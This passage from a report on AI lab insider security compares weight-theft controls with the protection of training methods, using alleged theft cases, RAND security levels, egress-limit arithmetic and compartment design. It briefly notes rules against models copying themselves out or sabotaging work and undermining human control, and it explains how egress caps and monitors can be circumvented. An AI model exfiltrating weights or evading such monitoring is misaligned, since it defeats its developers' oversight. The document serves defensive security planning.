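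xAI says it noticed the copying during a routine review of security logs, after Li had resigned. It also says that he admitted taking files at a meeting with its lawyers. In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order preserves the situation while a case continues, and is not a finding that the allegations are true.

xAI sued OpenAI separately that month, claiming that OpenAI had recruited its employees to obtain its secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 Judge Lin dismissed the complaint because xAI had not plausibly alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself. She allowed xAI to revise its claims, so her ruling did not end the dispute.

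If the allegations against Li are true, his case is closer to the theft of a training recipe than Ding's. Li worked on training Grok, so he would have needed detailed knowledge of at least part of the process. Compartments could have kept him away from the parts he did not work on. To protect the rest, xAI would have had to stop files from reaching personal devices, since it found the alleged copying in its logs only after it was over.

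### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had previously worked at Meta, became an engineer at OpenAI in July 2025, according to Combs (2026) in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*. Prosecutors allege that he secretly recorded meetings in an executive conference room. He was not authorised to enter the room or attend the meetings, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

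He allegedly used an internal AI tool to prepare. Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב* reports from the court documents that, between 17 August and 16 September 2026, he asked it where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff and which meetings were due in a particular room that day. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which summarises a Financial Times article, identifies the tool as Codex and adds that he asked for internal context, such as Slack messages, about a visit by Saudi officials on 9 September.

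These queries are mostly about people, places and times. The public ones include no request for a training technique, so the case does not show that an assistant revealed one. But a meeting schedule that seems harmless to the people who book rooms is useful to someone planning when to record. OpenAI could have limited who could search executives' schedules, or alerted its security staff when someone outside the executives' offices searched them repeatedly.

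OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September during a routine check. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port behind a television. The company installed a camera, which recorded Alfozan looking behind the television on 5 October. Later that day, security staff found a similar device in a bag with his identification. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

Prosecutors say his laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, made at dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. But they also say the recorder was installed around 28 September, two days before OpenAI found it, so it could have recorded only about 48 hours. If both the total and the date are right, most of the recordings were made earlier, without OpenAI noticing. At least one recording captured a meeting with representatives of a foreign government. Prosecutors have not said publicly whether any contain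 details of how OpenAI trains its models.

His motive is also unclear. In an October court filing, prosecutors said he might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. A member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for an AI venture. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer and say there is no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence.

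Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. A week earlier, prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At the hearing they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer. This does not contradict their earlier statement, because an engineer may have such material for legitimate work. His trial is due to start on 20 January, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

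OpenAI says it has no sign that Alfozan improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. If the charge is true, OpenAI already had a need-to-know rule for these meetings, but its physical security was too weak to enforce it. A better lock, disabled USB ports and more frequent searches would have helped more than a shorter list of attendees. OpenAI could not have refused to employ Saudi nationals, because federal and California law prevent it from excluding people for their nationality.

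### Which controls fit which cases

The table compares the cases. The last two columns are inferences from the public accounts, and the entries for Li and Alfozan describe allegations.

| Actor | Channel | Material | Needed for the job? | Most relevant control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown hacker, OpenAI | Company-wide messaging | Discussions of GPT-4's design | No | Smaller channels and stronger account security |
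| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Document sent to outsiders | Safety and security planning | Yes, he wrote it | Clear approval procedure |
| Ding, Google | Uploads to a personal account | Chips and supercomputer software | Probably much of it | Alerts for uploads to personal accounts |
| Li, xAI | Copies on a personal system | Files about Grok | Probably much of it | Blocks on copying to personal devices |
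| Alfozan, OpenAI | Hidden recorder | Executive meetings | No | Secure rooms and regular searches |

Need-to-know rules appear to help most with the 2023 intrusion. They could also have reduced how much was taken in the two file-copying cases. Suppose an engineer copies every useful file their account can open, and only 60% of those files concern their own work. Strict permissions would protect the other 40%, but the company would still lose the files the engineer knows best, which may well be the ones a new employer wants.

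Many companies check what departing staff have recently copied. This would make sense in a case like the one alleged against Li, where the copying came just before he left. It would have worked less well against Ding, whose main uploads ended about seven months before he resigned. He later downloaded the material to his own computer, but possibly from his personal account, which Google's ordinary monitoring would not necessarily cover. A check of only his last 90 days could therefore have missed most of the theft.

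### Why trade-secret law rewards restricted access

American trade-secret law gives companies another reason to limit access, because it protects only information that the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because other people do not know it and cannot easily discover it by proper means. This definition applies under both the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets a company sue someone who wrongfully takes or reveals a trade secret, and the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes the theft a crime. California's trade-secret law has similar requirements.

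A company that lets everyone read a valuable technique risks losing its legal protection as well as the secret. Access lists, like passwords and confidentiality agreements, help show a court that the company tried to protect the secret. They also help the company say exactly what the secret was and who was allowed to see it. But if staff routinely post restricted techniques in open Slack channels, a defendant can argue that the company did not follow its own rules.

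Trade secret law requires firms to take reasonable measures to protect their secrets, but the measures need not be perfect. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a case about drawings of printing press parts, Judge Richard Posner reasoned that if the law protected only firms that took extravagant precautions at the expense of productivity, firms would have less incentive to invest in better methods. The requirement therefore gives an AI developer a good reason to adopt modest need-to-know rules, but not the most disruptive ones.

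At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents were available to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors. Google said it had strict safeguards. The jury convicted him of theft, which required it to accept that Google had taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. It evidently did not think that wide access inside the company destroyed trade secret protection. One jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and Ding's appeal is still pending.

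A lawsuit also cannot undo what a rival has learned. A company can more easily sue the employee who took its files than the rival that hired the employee, as xAI found when Judge Lin dismissed its claims against OpenAI. OpenAI has made a related argument in a trade-secret case that Apple brought against it and former Apple employees, saying Apple has not shown that anyone stole confidential information, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself to Blame in Trade-Secret Fight*. A rival may also lawfully discover the same technique independently.

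The 2016 Act also protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Like California's SB 53, it does not cover an employee who sends a confidential design to an independent safety researcher.

### Leaks that nobody detects

None of the five cases involves an employee who simply told a rival what they remembered. This does not show that such leaks are rare, because a conversation usually leaves no evidence comparable to the logs from copied files or a recorder that someone can find.

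Suppose that secrets leak 100 times, 80 times through conversation and 20 times by routes that leave a trace. If companies detect half of the second kind but only 1% of the conversations, they will find ten leaks that left a trace and, on average, fewer than one conversation. More generally, if c is the true share of leaks that happen through conversation, and companies detect conversations at rate a and other leaks at rate b, then:

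share of detected leaks that are conversations = ca / (ca + (1 − c)b)

With these numbers, conversations make up about 7% of detected leaks, even though they make up 80% of all leaks. Five randomly chosen detected cases would include no conversations about 68% of the time, compared with about 98% if conversations made up only 20% of all leaks. Finding none in five cases is therefore only weak evidence that conversations make up 20% of all leaks rather than 80%.

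Detected cases are also unrepresentative in other ways. Careful thieves are harder to catch than careless ones, and Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling. Companies can keep a breach private, as OpenAI did in 2023. Prosecutors may also prioritize cases with a possible foreign connection. Leaks of weight files are easier to notice than leaks of techniques, because copies of the files can turn up online.

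A better estimate might come from the companies that receive secrets. An independent researcher could ask people who recently changed jobs whether they had used a confidential technique from their previous employer. Few would admit it directly, since the answer could expose them and their new employer to a lawsuit. The researcher could therefore ask each person to toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it landed heads, and answer truthfully if tails, so that nobody could tell whether any one "yes" was an admission.

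The researcher could still estimate the overall share. If 60% of 500 people answered "yes", about 50 percentage points would come from the coin landing heads. The other 10 points would come from the half who answered truthfully, so the estimate would be 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. The true share would probably be between about 11% and 29%. It could be higher, because some people might lie even with the coin to protect them, and others might not realise that a technique was confidential.

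## Why controls on weight files do not protect training methods

A company has a good chance of stopping a thief before copies of its model weights turn up online. The files are very large, they can stay on a few servers, and most people who use a model never have to read the numbers inside it. A training recipe is harder to protect because it is small, it can't be confined to a few servers, and the people who use it generally have to read it.

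Nevo and colleagues worked out in detail how to use these advantages after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies. They studied weights partly because a developer's other secrets are harder to protect, and did not cover architectures, training data or source code.

### RAND's controls against insiders

RAND's second security level for model weights does not cover insiders, although Nevo and colleagues consider them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Most of the defences against insiders begin at the third level.

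The company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and serving customers, and researchers cannot make their own copies. The other controls depend on this because the company can't protect copies it doesn't know about.

Nevo and colleagues suggest that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights with limits on the output, at most 50 should be able to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to copy them. Experts disagreed sharply about such numbers. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impractical.

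Multi-party authorisation means that nobody can perform a sensitive action without another person's approval. At RAND's third level, at least two people have to approve any change to sensitive code. Copying the full weights requires several approvals each time, including one from a senior executive. The software must not include a way to bypass these approvals, such as a button that forces a change through.

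Suppose 20 people can copy the weights, and each has a one in a thousand chance of trying to steal them in a given year. If any of them could act alone, the chance of a theft would be about 2% a year. If a theft required two willing people, and each decided independently, the chance would be about 0.02%. In this example, a careless approver is a bigger danger than an accomplice. If colleagues approve one malicious request in 20 without checking it properly, the chance of a theft rises to about 0.1%.

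A hardened interface lets staff use the weights without reading them. For ordinary use, it accepts text and returns text. For further training, it lets researchers send data through the model and send corrections back. Such interfaces are hard to design well. For example, a thief could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns a single weight. Nevo and colleagues warn that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings give full access to the weights, so a company that required such an interface would have to replace or isolate those tools.

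The company logs every sensitive interaction in a form that nobody can edit. Security staff review a sample, and software checks for unusual behaviour such as a surge in outgoing data.

### Why size protects weights but not recipes

An egress limit, or cap on outgoing data, works best for very large files. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, or 1 terabyte in total, and the company lets each account send out 1 gigabyte a day. One account would need 1,000 days to copy the model, which would probably be badly out of date by then.

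A training recipe might take up 50 kilobytes, or roughly 8,500 words. Sending it out would use 1/20,000 of a day's allowance, and a spoken summary would use none. To delay the recipe by 1,000 days as well, the company would have to lower the cap to 50 bytes a day, or about eight words.

A stricter cap on outgoing data does little to protect the training recipe. Nevo and colleagues give the example of a researcher who may take out 1 gigabyte a month, with at most 50 accounts given such a quota. That researcher could send out the recipe on the first day, though copying the model at that rate would take 83 years.

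These numbers also overstate how well the cap protects weights. A thief can round each weight to half a byte and still have a model that works fairly well. Many large models use only some of their weights for each piece of text, and Nevo and colleagues think even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. Several employees could also work together, or an outsider could take over several accounts. The table applies these possibilities to both caps.

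| What the thief takes | Size | One account, 1 GB a day | One account, 1 GB a month | 50 accounts, 1 GB a month each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full weights | 1 TB | 1,000 days | 83 years | 20 months |
| Weights rounded to half a byte | 500 GB | 500 days | 42 years | 10 months |
| A quarter of the rounded weights | 125 GB | 125 days | 10 years | 2.5 months |
| Written recipe | 50 KB | At once | At once | At once |
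| Spoken summary | None | No limit applies | No limit applies | No limit applies |

Nevo and colleagues advise companies to assume that the useful part of a model is no more than a tenth the size of the full file. Their experts disagreed strongly about egress limits, which restrict how much data can leave a network. Some thought the limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The limits would stop working if developers learned to fit dangerous capabilities into much smaller models.

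### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Weights have leaked after companies gave outsiders legitimate access to them. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, someone posted a public download link for the weights on the message board 4chan. The source was presumably an approved researcher, or someone who had got the files from one. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model by the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

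In both cases the company had handed over the files, so it could no longer control who copied them. Even an egress limit might not have helped Meta much, because the smallest LLaMA model took up about 14 gigabytes, which one account could have sent out in two weeks under the hypothetical daily cap. Meta had also published a paper describing LLaMA's architecture and training data, so whoever leaked the weights did not reveal a secret method. The leaks are a good argument for storing weights centrally, but they don't show how training methods leak.

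### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic (2026) still publishes a plan from October 2024 for its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for models that could be dangerous if misused. The company planned to end permanent, high-privilege access to weights. To get temporary access, employees would have to justify each request, get a colleague's approval and confirm their identity with a hardware device. Anthropic also planned to give researchers tools that did not expose the weights, and to set up fake weight files as bait for intruders.

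The plan also covered training methods. Anthropic intended to set permissions by role for training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings researchers choose for a training run) and to monitor access to its most valuable intellectual property. The plan was not binding, though Anthropic said many of the measures were already in place.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and it defined sophisticated insiders as anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it excluded the employees best placed to steal a model. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company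 deploy or store a model beyond certain danger thresholds only if it had the ASL-3 safeguards in place, so narrowing the standard also made this condition easier to meet. The controls may still have restrained these insiders in practice, but Anthropic no longer had to show that they would.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also plans to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and models. This could help detect theft of training methods as well as weights, if the logs cover the code and documents that contain those methods.

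The industry recommendations are far more demanding. Once AI can do the work of a developer's whole research staff, Anthropic thinks a company should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including chief executives, could not do much more to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own, and their discussion of theft is about weights. A researcher who took a training method to a rival might cause no catastrophic harm, in which case the leak would fall outside the policy's purpose.

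### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes similar controls. Employees needed approval from more than one person to open storage that held sensitive weights, and their access expired unless they renewed it. The company used GPT-4 to suggest narrow permissions for each request, and people checked its suggestions. Changes to the deployed infrastructure code also required several approvals.

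As described in June 2024, OpenAI's research systems blocked outgoing traffic except to approved internet addresses. A company could sensibly combine this with an egress cap, since the address list limits where data can go and the cap limits how much can leave. OpenAI said it wanted to protect "algorithmic secrets" as well as weights, but an address list on its research computers does not protect a technique that staff have written up in Slack. OpenAI also said at the time that its controls would change.

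OpenAI's more general safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, also covers insiders. Delaney and colleagues quote its statement that safeguards need to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". This is a sensible aim, but outsiders cannot learn from it how many employees can reach the weights or what would happen if two of them worked together.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. Version 3.0, from 2025, recommends roughly the second level for several kinds of dangerous capability and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Since RAND's second level does not cover insiders, the recommended protection against staff depends on what the model can do. Delaney and colleagues also cite the framework's measures for internally used models that might undermine human control. These measures guard against the model's own actions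 and would do little to stop an engineer from describing how Google trained it.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or changes by "internal or external parties". New York's RAISE Act has substantially identical text, according to Delaney and colleagues. Because there is no minimum standard, a developer could comply with much weaker controls than RAND recommends.

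Under California law, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. The theft of weights counts as such an incident if it leads to death or injury, but the law has no equivalent category for a stolen training recipe.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work. Its measures focus on unreleased weights, for example through background checks on staff who could read or change them. Delaney and colleagues say that signatories must also describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. Developers that don't sign must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

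These rules make sense as safety laws, because someone who steals a dangerous model can use it immediately. Most training methods are commercial secrets, which developers already have strong reasons to protect. The rules are less satisfactory if a stolen method would let a hostile government build a dangerous model of its own.

### Which insider risks remain

The table shows how much each control helps with the two kinds of secret. The entries for training methods are inferences from how the controls work.

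| Control | Theft of weights | Leaks of training methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central storage | Leaves no stray copies to steal | Covers the main files, but not messages, notes or memories |
| Few authorised accounts | Leaves few people who could take the files | Helps, but researchers need the methods for their daily work |
| Multi-party authorisation | Forces a thief to find an accomplice or fool an approver | Can protect a document, but not a conversation |
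| Egress limit | Delays a thief by months or years | Almost none |
| Hardened interface | Lets staff use a model they cannot copy | Little, since the person training the model knows the method |
| Logging | Reveals unusual access and large transfers | Shows who opened a file, but not whom they told |

Multi-party authorisation can spread training methods, since reviewers learn them from the code changes they approve. The risk is usually worth taking, because a reviewer may catch sabotage or a serious mistake. A company could reduce the risk by choosing reviewers who already know the method.

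The isolated network is the clearest example of a control that protects weights but not training methods. Nevo and colleagues would let engineers there do anything with the weights, as long as they brought no electronic devices in or out. They reason that people can carry very little in their memories or on paper. This is plainly right for weights, since someone who memorised a kilobyte every evening would need 2.7 million years to take away a terabyte. But the same person could learn a 50-kilobyte training recipe in 50 evenings, and probably its most valuable page in two or three.

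Controls on weights partly protect training methods, because stolen weights reveal some of how the model was trained. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore propose that developers secure their weights first, then add measures to protect insights. At their third level, these measures include limits on copying text and capturing screens, a ban on removable storage, and compartments. They would disrupt daily work more than controls on weights do, because people use training methods in their code, documents and conversations all day.

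As far as the public knows, nobody took weights in any of the five cases in the previous section. This could mean that the controls on weights work, that thieves wanted something else, or that companies kept other thefts quiet. The cases do show that an insider can do serious damage without taking weights. Limiting access to Google's weights, for example, would not have stopped Linwei Ding.

A developer's claims about the security of its weights are a poor guide to how well it protects its training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably choose their fourth level of security for weights and only the second for insights. Such a company could require a senior executive's approval to copy a model but rely on its researchers' discretion not to reveal how they trained it.

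## Dividing training knowledge into compartments

Discretion works only while every researcher remembers what is secret and who may hear it. A company that wants more protection has to decide in advance who may see each part of its training recipe and set up its computers to enforce those decisions.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how to do this in five stages, which they call insight security levels (ISLs). Each level is meant to stop one of RAND's five classes of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it. Compartments begin informally at ISL2 and become stricter at higher levels.

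### Setting up a compartment

A company starts by choosing the boundaries. RAND suggests drawing them where people need different access, or where the company holds secrets in different forms, such as code and documents. For example, a company might separate new architectures from methods of processing training data, or existing capabilities from plans for future research. A boundary around the architecture would affect many people's work, because at least three of the six roles described earlier need to know part of it. The data filters are easier to start with, since few people outside the data team use them.

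*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper about secret tampering with AI models, suggests dividing the filters as well. One team might detect spam while another looked for steganography (messages hidden in ordinary-looking text), so that no insider understood the whole process. The paper acknowledges that compartments have downsides. Even with the filters divided, someone who could compare the text before and after filtering might work out much of what the filters do.

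Each compartment needs an owner to decide who may join it and what information may leave. The owner should understand the research, because a security officer might not notice which detail in a summary reveals the method. But if the company blames owners for leaks and never for delays, they will refuse too many requests, as the intelligence agencies did before September 2001. The company could discourage this by recording refusals and waiting times and letting researchers appeal.

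The owner then lists the authorised people by name. RAND's summary of ISL2 includes such lists, but its detailed account introduces them at ISL3. At ISL3, the company's account system is linked directly to the list, so removing a name ends that person's access to every connected system. Each compartment also has a meaningless code name, and the record of what the code names stand for is secret.

METR uses some of these methods for secrets that developers share with it. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff refer to an unreleased model by a code name such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of its code that only the people working on that evaluation can open. It praises staff who handle secrets carefully and has a Slack channel for reporting possible lapses. These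 habits are probably easier to keep up at METR than at a large developer, because each evaluation has a small team and lasts a limited time.

Software can enforce an access list for files, but not for conversations. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) contrasts human organisations, which rely on training, monitoring and punishment to maintain compartments, with AI agents, which cannot open a document they lack access to, whatever their instructions or incentives. A person's account without access cannot open the document either, but any person or agent with access can pass on what it contains.

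When information has to move between compartments, the company should record what moved, who approved it and who received it. It should also remove people's access to a project when their work on it ends. At ISL2, RAND calls for companies to close the accounts of departing staff promptly, recover their devices, confirm that they have returned or deleted any data in personal accounts, and remind them of their confidentiality agreements. A company also needs to do some of this when people change teams, though old permissions are easy to forget when the person still works there.

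### Roles, attributes and temporary access

Role-based access control gives permissions to a job rather than to an individual. A company might let every data curator read the data filters and the results of small training runs. If a curator moves to the evaluation team, the company changes their role and the permissions change with it. RAND introduces this method at ISL2. The law firm Fenwick's *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* advises AI companies to limit staff to the datasets, code and systems their role requires. The method works badly if the roles are too broad. A single role called "researcher" could give 800 people access to everything any of them needs.

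Attribute-based access control, which RAND adds at ISL3, checks several facts about each request, such as the person's role, project and location, and whether the company manages their device. A pretraining researcher could open the recipe from a company laptop in the office, but not from the same laptop in a hotel. This is more precise than checking roles alone, but the company has to keep more information up to date. If its records list the wrong project for someone, the software will wrongly grant or deny access.

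Just-in-time access, which RAND also adds at ISL3, gives someone a permission for a particular task and then removes it automatically. An engineer who has to repair a storage server might submit a ticket and receive administrator rights for two hours. If this happened once a week, the engineer would hold those rights only 1.2% of the time (2/168), so a thief who stole the password at a random moment would probably get no special rights. However, the thief could wait for the next repair or request access in the engineer's name, so somebody still has to check that the request makes sense.

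A company can combine role-based, attribute-based and time-limited access. For example, an engineer's role could make them eligible to repair servers, the system would check that they were using a company device, and their permission would expire after two hours.

### The training recipe at each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what happens at each level when Dr Chen asks about the training recipe. Without compartments, her colleague posts the full recipe in Slack. RAND imagines that the recipe saves hundreds of millions of dollars of compute, yet the company has no record of who read it. The table shows what changes with compartments.

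| Level | What Dr Chen receives | Who approves it | What an attacker with her account obtains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No compartments | The full recipe, through Slack | Nobody | The full recipe |
| ISL1 | The full recipe, from the training team's repository | Nobody | The full recipe and anything else open to all staff |
| ISL2 | A summary of how efficiency varies with the data | The head of the training team | Her team's files and the summary |
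| ISL3 | A checked summary, sent through a logged channel | The owner of the training compartment | Her team's files and the summary |
| ISL4 | A summary with a hidden mark that identifies her copy | Two authorised members of the training compartment | Her team's files and the marked summary |
| ISL5 | A summary that staff carry to her building on removable media | Two researchers prepare it and a security officer reviews it | The same, but only from inside her team's isolated network |

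At ISL1, the company has good passwords, encrypted messages and protected laptops, but any employee can still read the recipe. At ISL2, Dr Chen asks her manager for the recipe, and her manager asks the head of the training team, who decides that she needs only the summary. She can't open the training team's repository, but only good judgement stops a member of that team from pasting the recipe into Slack again.

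At ISL3, the training team's compartment is called ALPINE and the data team's is SUMMIT. An ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. Monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. An insider who requested material from one compartment after another would leave a pattern that security staff could investigate.

ISL4 gives each compartment its own encryption keys, so someone who took over every SUMMIT server still could not read ALPINE's files. The software also tags any document that Dr Chen bases on the summary and restricts where she can send it.

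By ISL5, she doesn't know who works in ALPINE. She sends her question to administrators who can see that a request exists but not its technical content. Two people deliver the answer by hand, and the company wipes the media afterwards.

Moving from ISL1 to ISL2, where the summary replaces the recipe, brings the biggest improvement against a thief who has only Dr Chen's account. This thief would see much the same document at the higher levels, which are more useful against attackers who can take over servers, recruit staff or exploit a colleague's mistake. A company worried mainly about stolen passwords could therefore get much of the benefit from separate repositories and short summaries.

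RAND invented the scenario to explain its levels, so it is not evidence that they work. RAND assumes that the summary reveals nothing important and does not say how long Dr Chen waits. If the company handled 50 such requests a week and each summary took two hours to write, the summaries would take 100 hours a week, the full-time work of two and a half researchers. If two researchers prepared every summary together, as at ISL5, the work would occupy five researchers full-time.

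### What the levels add to daily work

The next table gives the main additions at each level. RAND lists many more, including protections for software and hardware suppliers.

| Level | Compartments | Monitoring | Staff | Places and devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it | Software blocks known malicious websites | Security training, exit procedures and protection for whistleblowers | Encrypted, centrally managed laptops and phones |
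| ISL3 | Code names, lists and a confidentiality agreement for each compartment | Alerts for unusual behaviour and for transfers between compartments | Background screening and random spot checks | No personal devices or USB drives for AI research, clear desks and screened windows |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys, and two people to open the most sensitive material | Marked copies, decoys and checks on travel, building entry and messages | Reporting of personal relationships, travel approval and compulsory holidays | Soundproof rooms, no Wi-Fi, searches on leaving and remote work only from approved offices |
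| ISL5 | Staff in the most sensitive compartments belong to only one | Checks on all media before and after a transfer | Government-style clearances and stricter travel limits | Isolated, shielded buildings, no remote work and possibly housing on site |

ISL2 would barely change most researchers' daily work, though they would occasionally have to wait for a summary. At ISL3, they could no longer read research documents on their own phones or freely copy text out of a secure system. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider ISL3 comparable to what careful defence contractors already do. That suggests a business can operate this way, but a contractor that builds equipment to a fixed specification may depend less on casual exchanges between teams than an AI laboratory does.

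Monitoring software can learn what each person normally does and raise an alert when their behaviour changes. Catching leakers this way is difficult because few employees leak secrets, while many sometimes do something unusual. Suppose one person in a company of 1,000 leaks in a given year. If the software flags 80% of leakers and 2% of everyone else, it will probably flag the leaker, but it will also flag about 20 innocent people. On average, only about one in 26 of the people it flags would have leaked anything, so an alert is worth checking but is weak grounds for an accusation.

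At ISL4, monitoring extends to the content of staff communications, trips to high-risk countries and unusual meetings. This might catch a spy who never opens an unusual file, but it could also discourage an employee from reporting a danger. Mint reported that security officers examined three researchers' personal phones during OpenAI's leak inquiry. RAND's ISL4 ban on sharing insights through any mobile messaging app would give a company more reason to examine personal phones. A company could limit the harm by excluding its reporting channels from the monitoring and having someone outside the security team approve searches.

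ISL4 also includes ways to trace a leak after it happens. A company could give each reader a slightly different copy of a document. With six details that can each take two forms, it could make 64 versions (2^6), enough for a compartment of 50 people. But two readers who compared their copies would find the differences, and someone who described the method aloud might leave out the altered details. Those details also must not matter to the research, or the company could spoil its own experiments.

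Personnel vetting is weakest against people with nothing incriminating in their past. Background screening at ISL3 may reveal a false qualification or a conviction, but a foreign intelligence service can choose a candidate with a clean record. RAND says such people remain difficult to detect at ISL4 and relies mainly on compartments to limit what they can access. Clearances at ISL5 are a more direct defence, though RAND calls them imperfect too.

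Clearances would also bring back the problem of excluding good researchers, because RAND's example limits access to cleared US persons and rules out routine sharing with foreign nationals. A private company probably could not impose such a rule without a legal requirement or a government contract. Gekker and colleagues therefore list vetting for access to sensitive AI capabilities among the tasks that need cooperation between government and industry.

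Physical separation is the slowest measure to introduce. Secure buildings can take years to design, build and accredit, so a company may have to start before it knows whether it will need them, which many would hesitate to do. NDTV quotes Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, as saying that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". This is only one former employee's view, but it helps explain why a company that agreed with RAND about the threat might still stop at ISL2 or ISL3.

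### Compartments in shared code

Much of a training recipe is in code that many teams use, so the company has to divide the code in a way that still lets it run. It can keep sensitive code in separate repositories, restrict who reviews it, define fixed interfaces between components, and store the training settings separately from the code.

Separate repositories are the simplest of these. Plumb (2026) explains in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that a monorepo makes it easier to work across a company's code but does not isolate projects as separate repositories do. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories, according to UA.News. However, a change affecting two repositories needs two sets of edits, and neither team may be able to test the whole change. AI coding agents would also be less useful, since they work better when they can see the surrounding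 code.

Plumb's article also distinguishes between what an account can read and what it can change or merge (add to the shared code). When researchers from Hacktron reached OpenAI's monorepo through an employee's account, they proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the source code. Requiring a colleague's approval before any merge would help stop an intruder from sabotaging the code, but it would not protect a training method, because a thief can steal the method just by reading it.

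A compartment's code stays secret only if its reviewers belong to the compartment. Even a small team could usually find a reviewer, since one is often enough. But if the company has a rule like Google's, which requires approval from someone certified in the programming language used, a team of three might have nobody qualified to approve a change. The same two or three people would also keep approving each other's work indefinitely, which makes mistakes and sabotage easier to miss. A programmer could sometimes split a change in two and send the part that reveals nothing secret to an outside reviewer.

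A stable interface fixes what one component gives another and what it gets back. An optimiser, for example, receives the measured errors and returns changes to the weights. Infrastructure engineers could build and test their software with Adam, a well-known public optimiser, while the company kept its own optimiser in a restricted repository. The training system would later replace Adam with the company's optimiser.

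This would hide the optimiser's equations but not everything about it. Adam stores two extra numbers for each weight, and an engineer who saw that the secret optimiser stored only one would learn something useful. New research could also produce a better optimiser that needs information the interface does not supply. Its inventors would have to ask for that information, and the request would be a clue. Stable interfaces therefore suit established infrastructure better than early research.

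The company can protect the training settings by leaving named blanks in the general code and keeping the values in a restricted store. Software fills in the blanks when a run starts and removes the combined file when the run ends. RAND's ISL3 includes a general measure of this kind, called just-in-time coalescing. The company would also have to restrict experiment dashboards and error logs, because these often show the settings in full.

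| Measure | Basis | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate repositories | OpenAI says it does this; Plumb explains how they isolate projects | Changes that cross repositories are harder to make and test |
| Reviewers limited to the compartment | Inference from RAND's authorisation lists | Fewer independent people check the code |
| Stable interfaces | Inference from RAND's aim of separating kinds of insight | Research often changes what components need from each other |
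| Settings apart from general code | Inference from RAND's just-in-time coalescing | Logs and dashboards may reveal the values |

### What compartments cannot stop

A compartment cannot keep a secret from the people who need it for their work. If an ALPINE researcher decides to sell the training recipe, the company will lose it even if every control between ALPINE and SUMMIT works perfectly. Monitoring might detect the researcher copying files, and a confidentiality agreement might discourage the sale, but neither removes the researcher's knowledge of the recipe.

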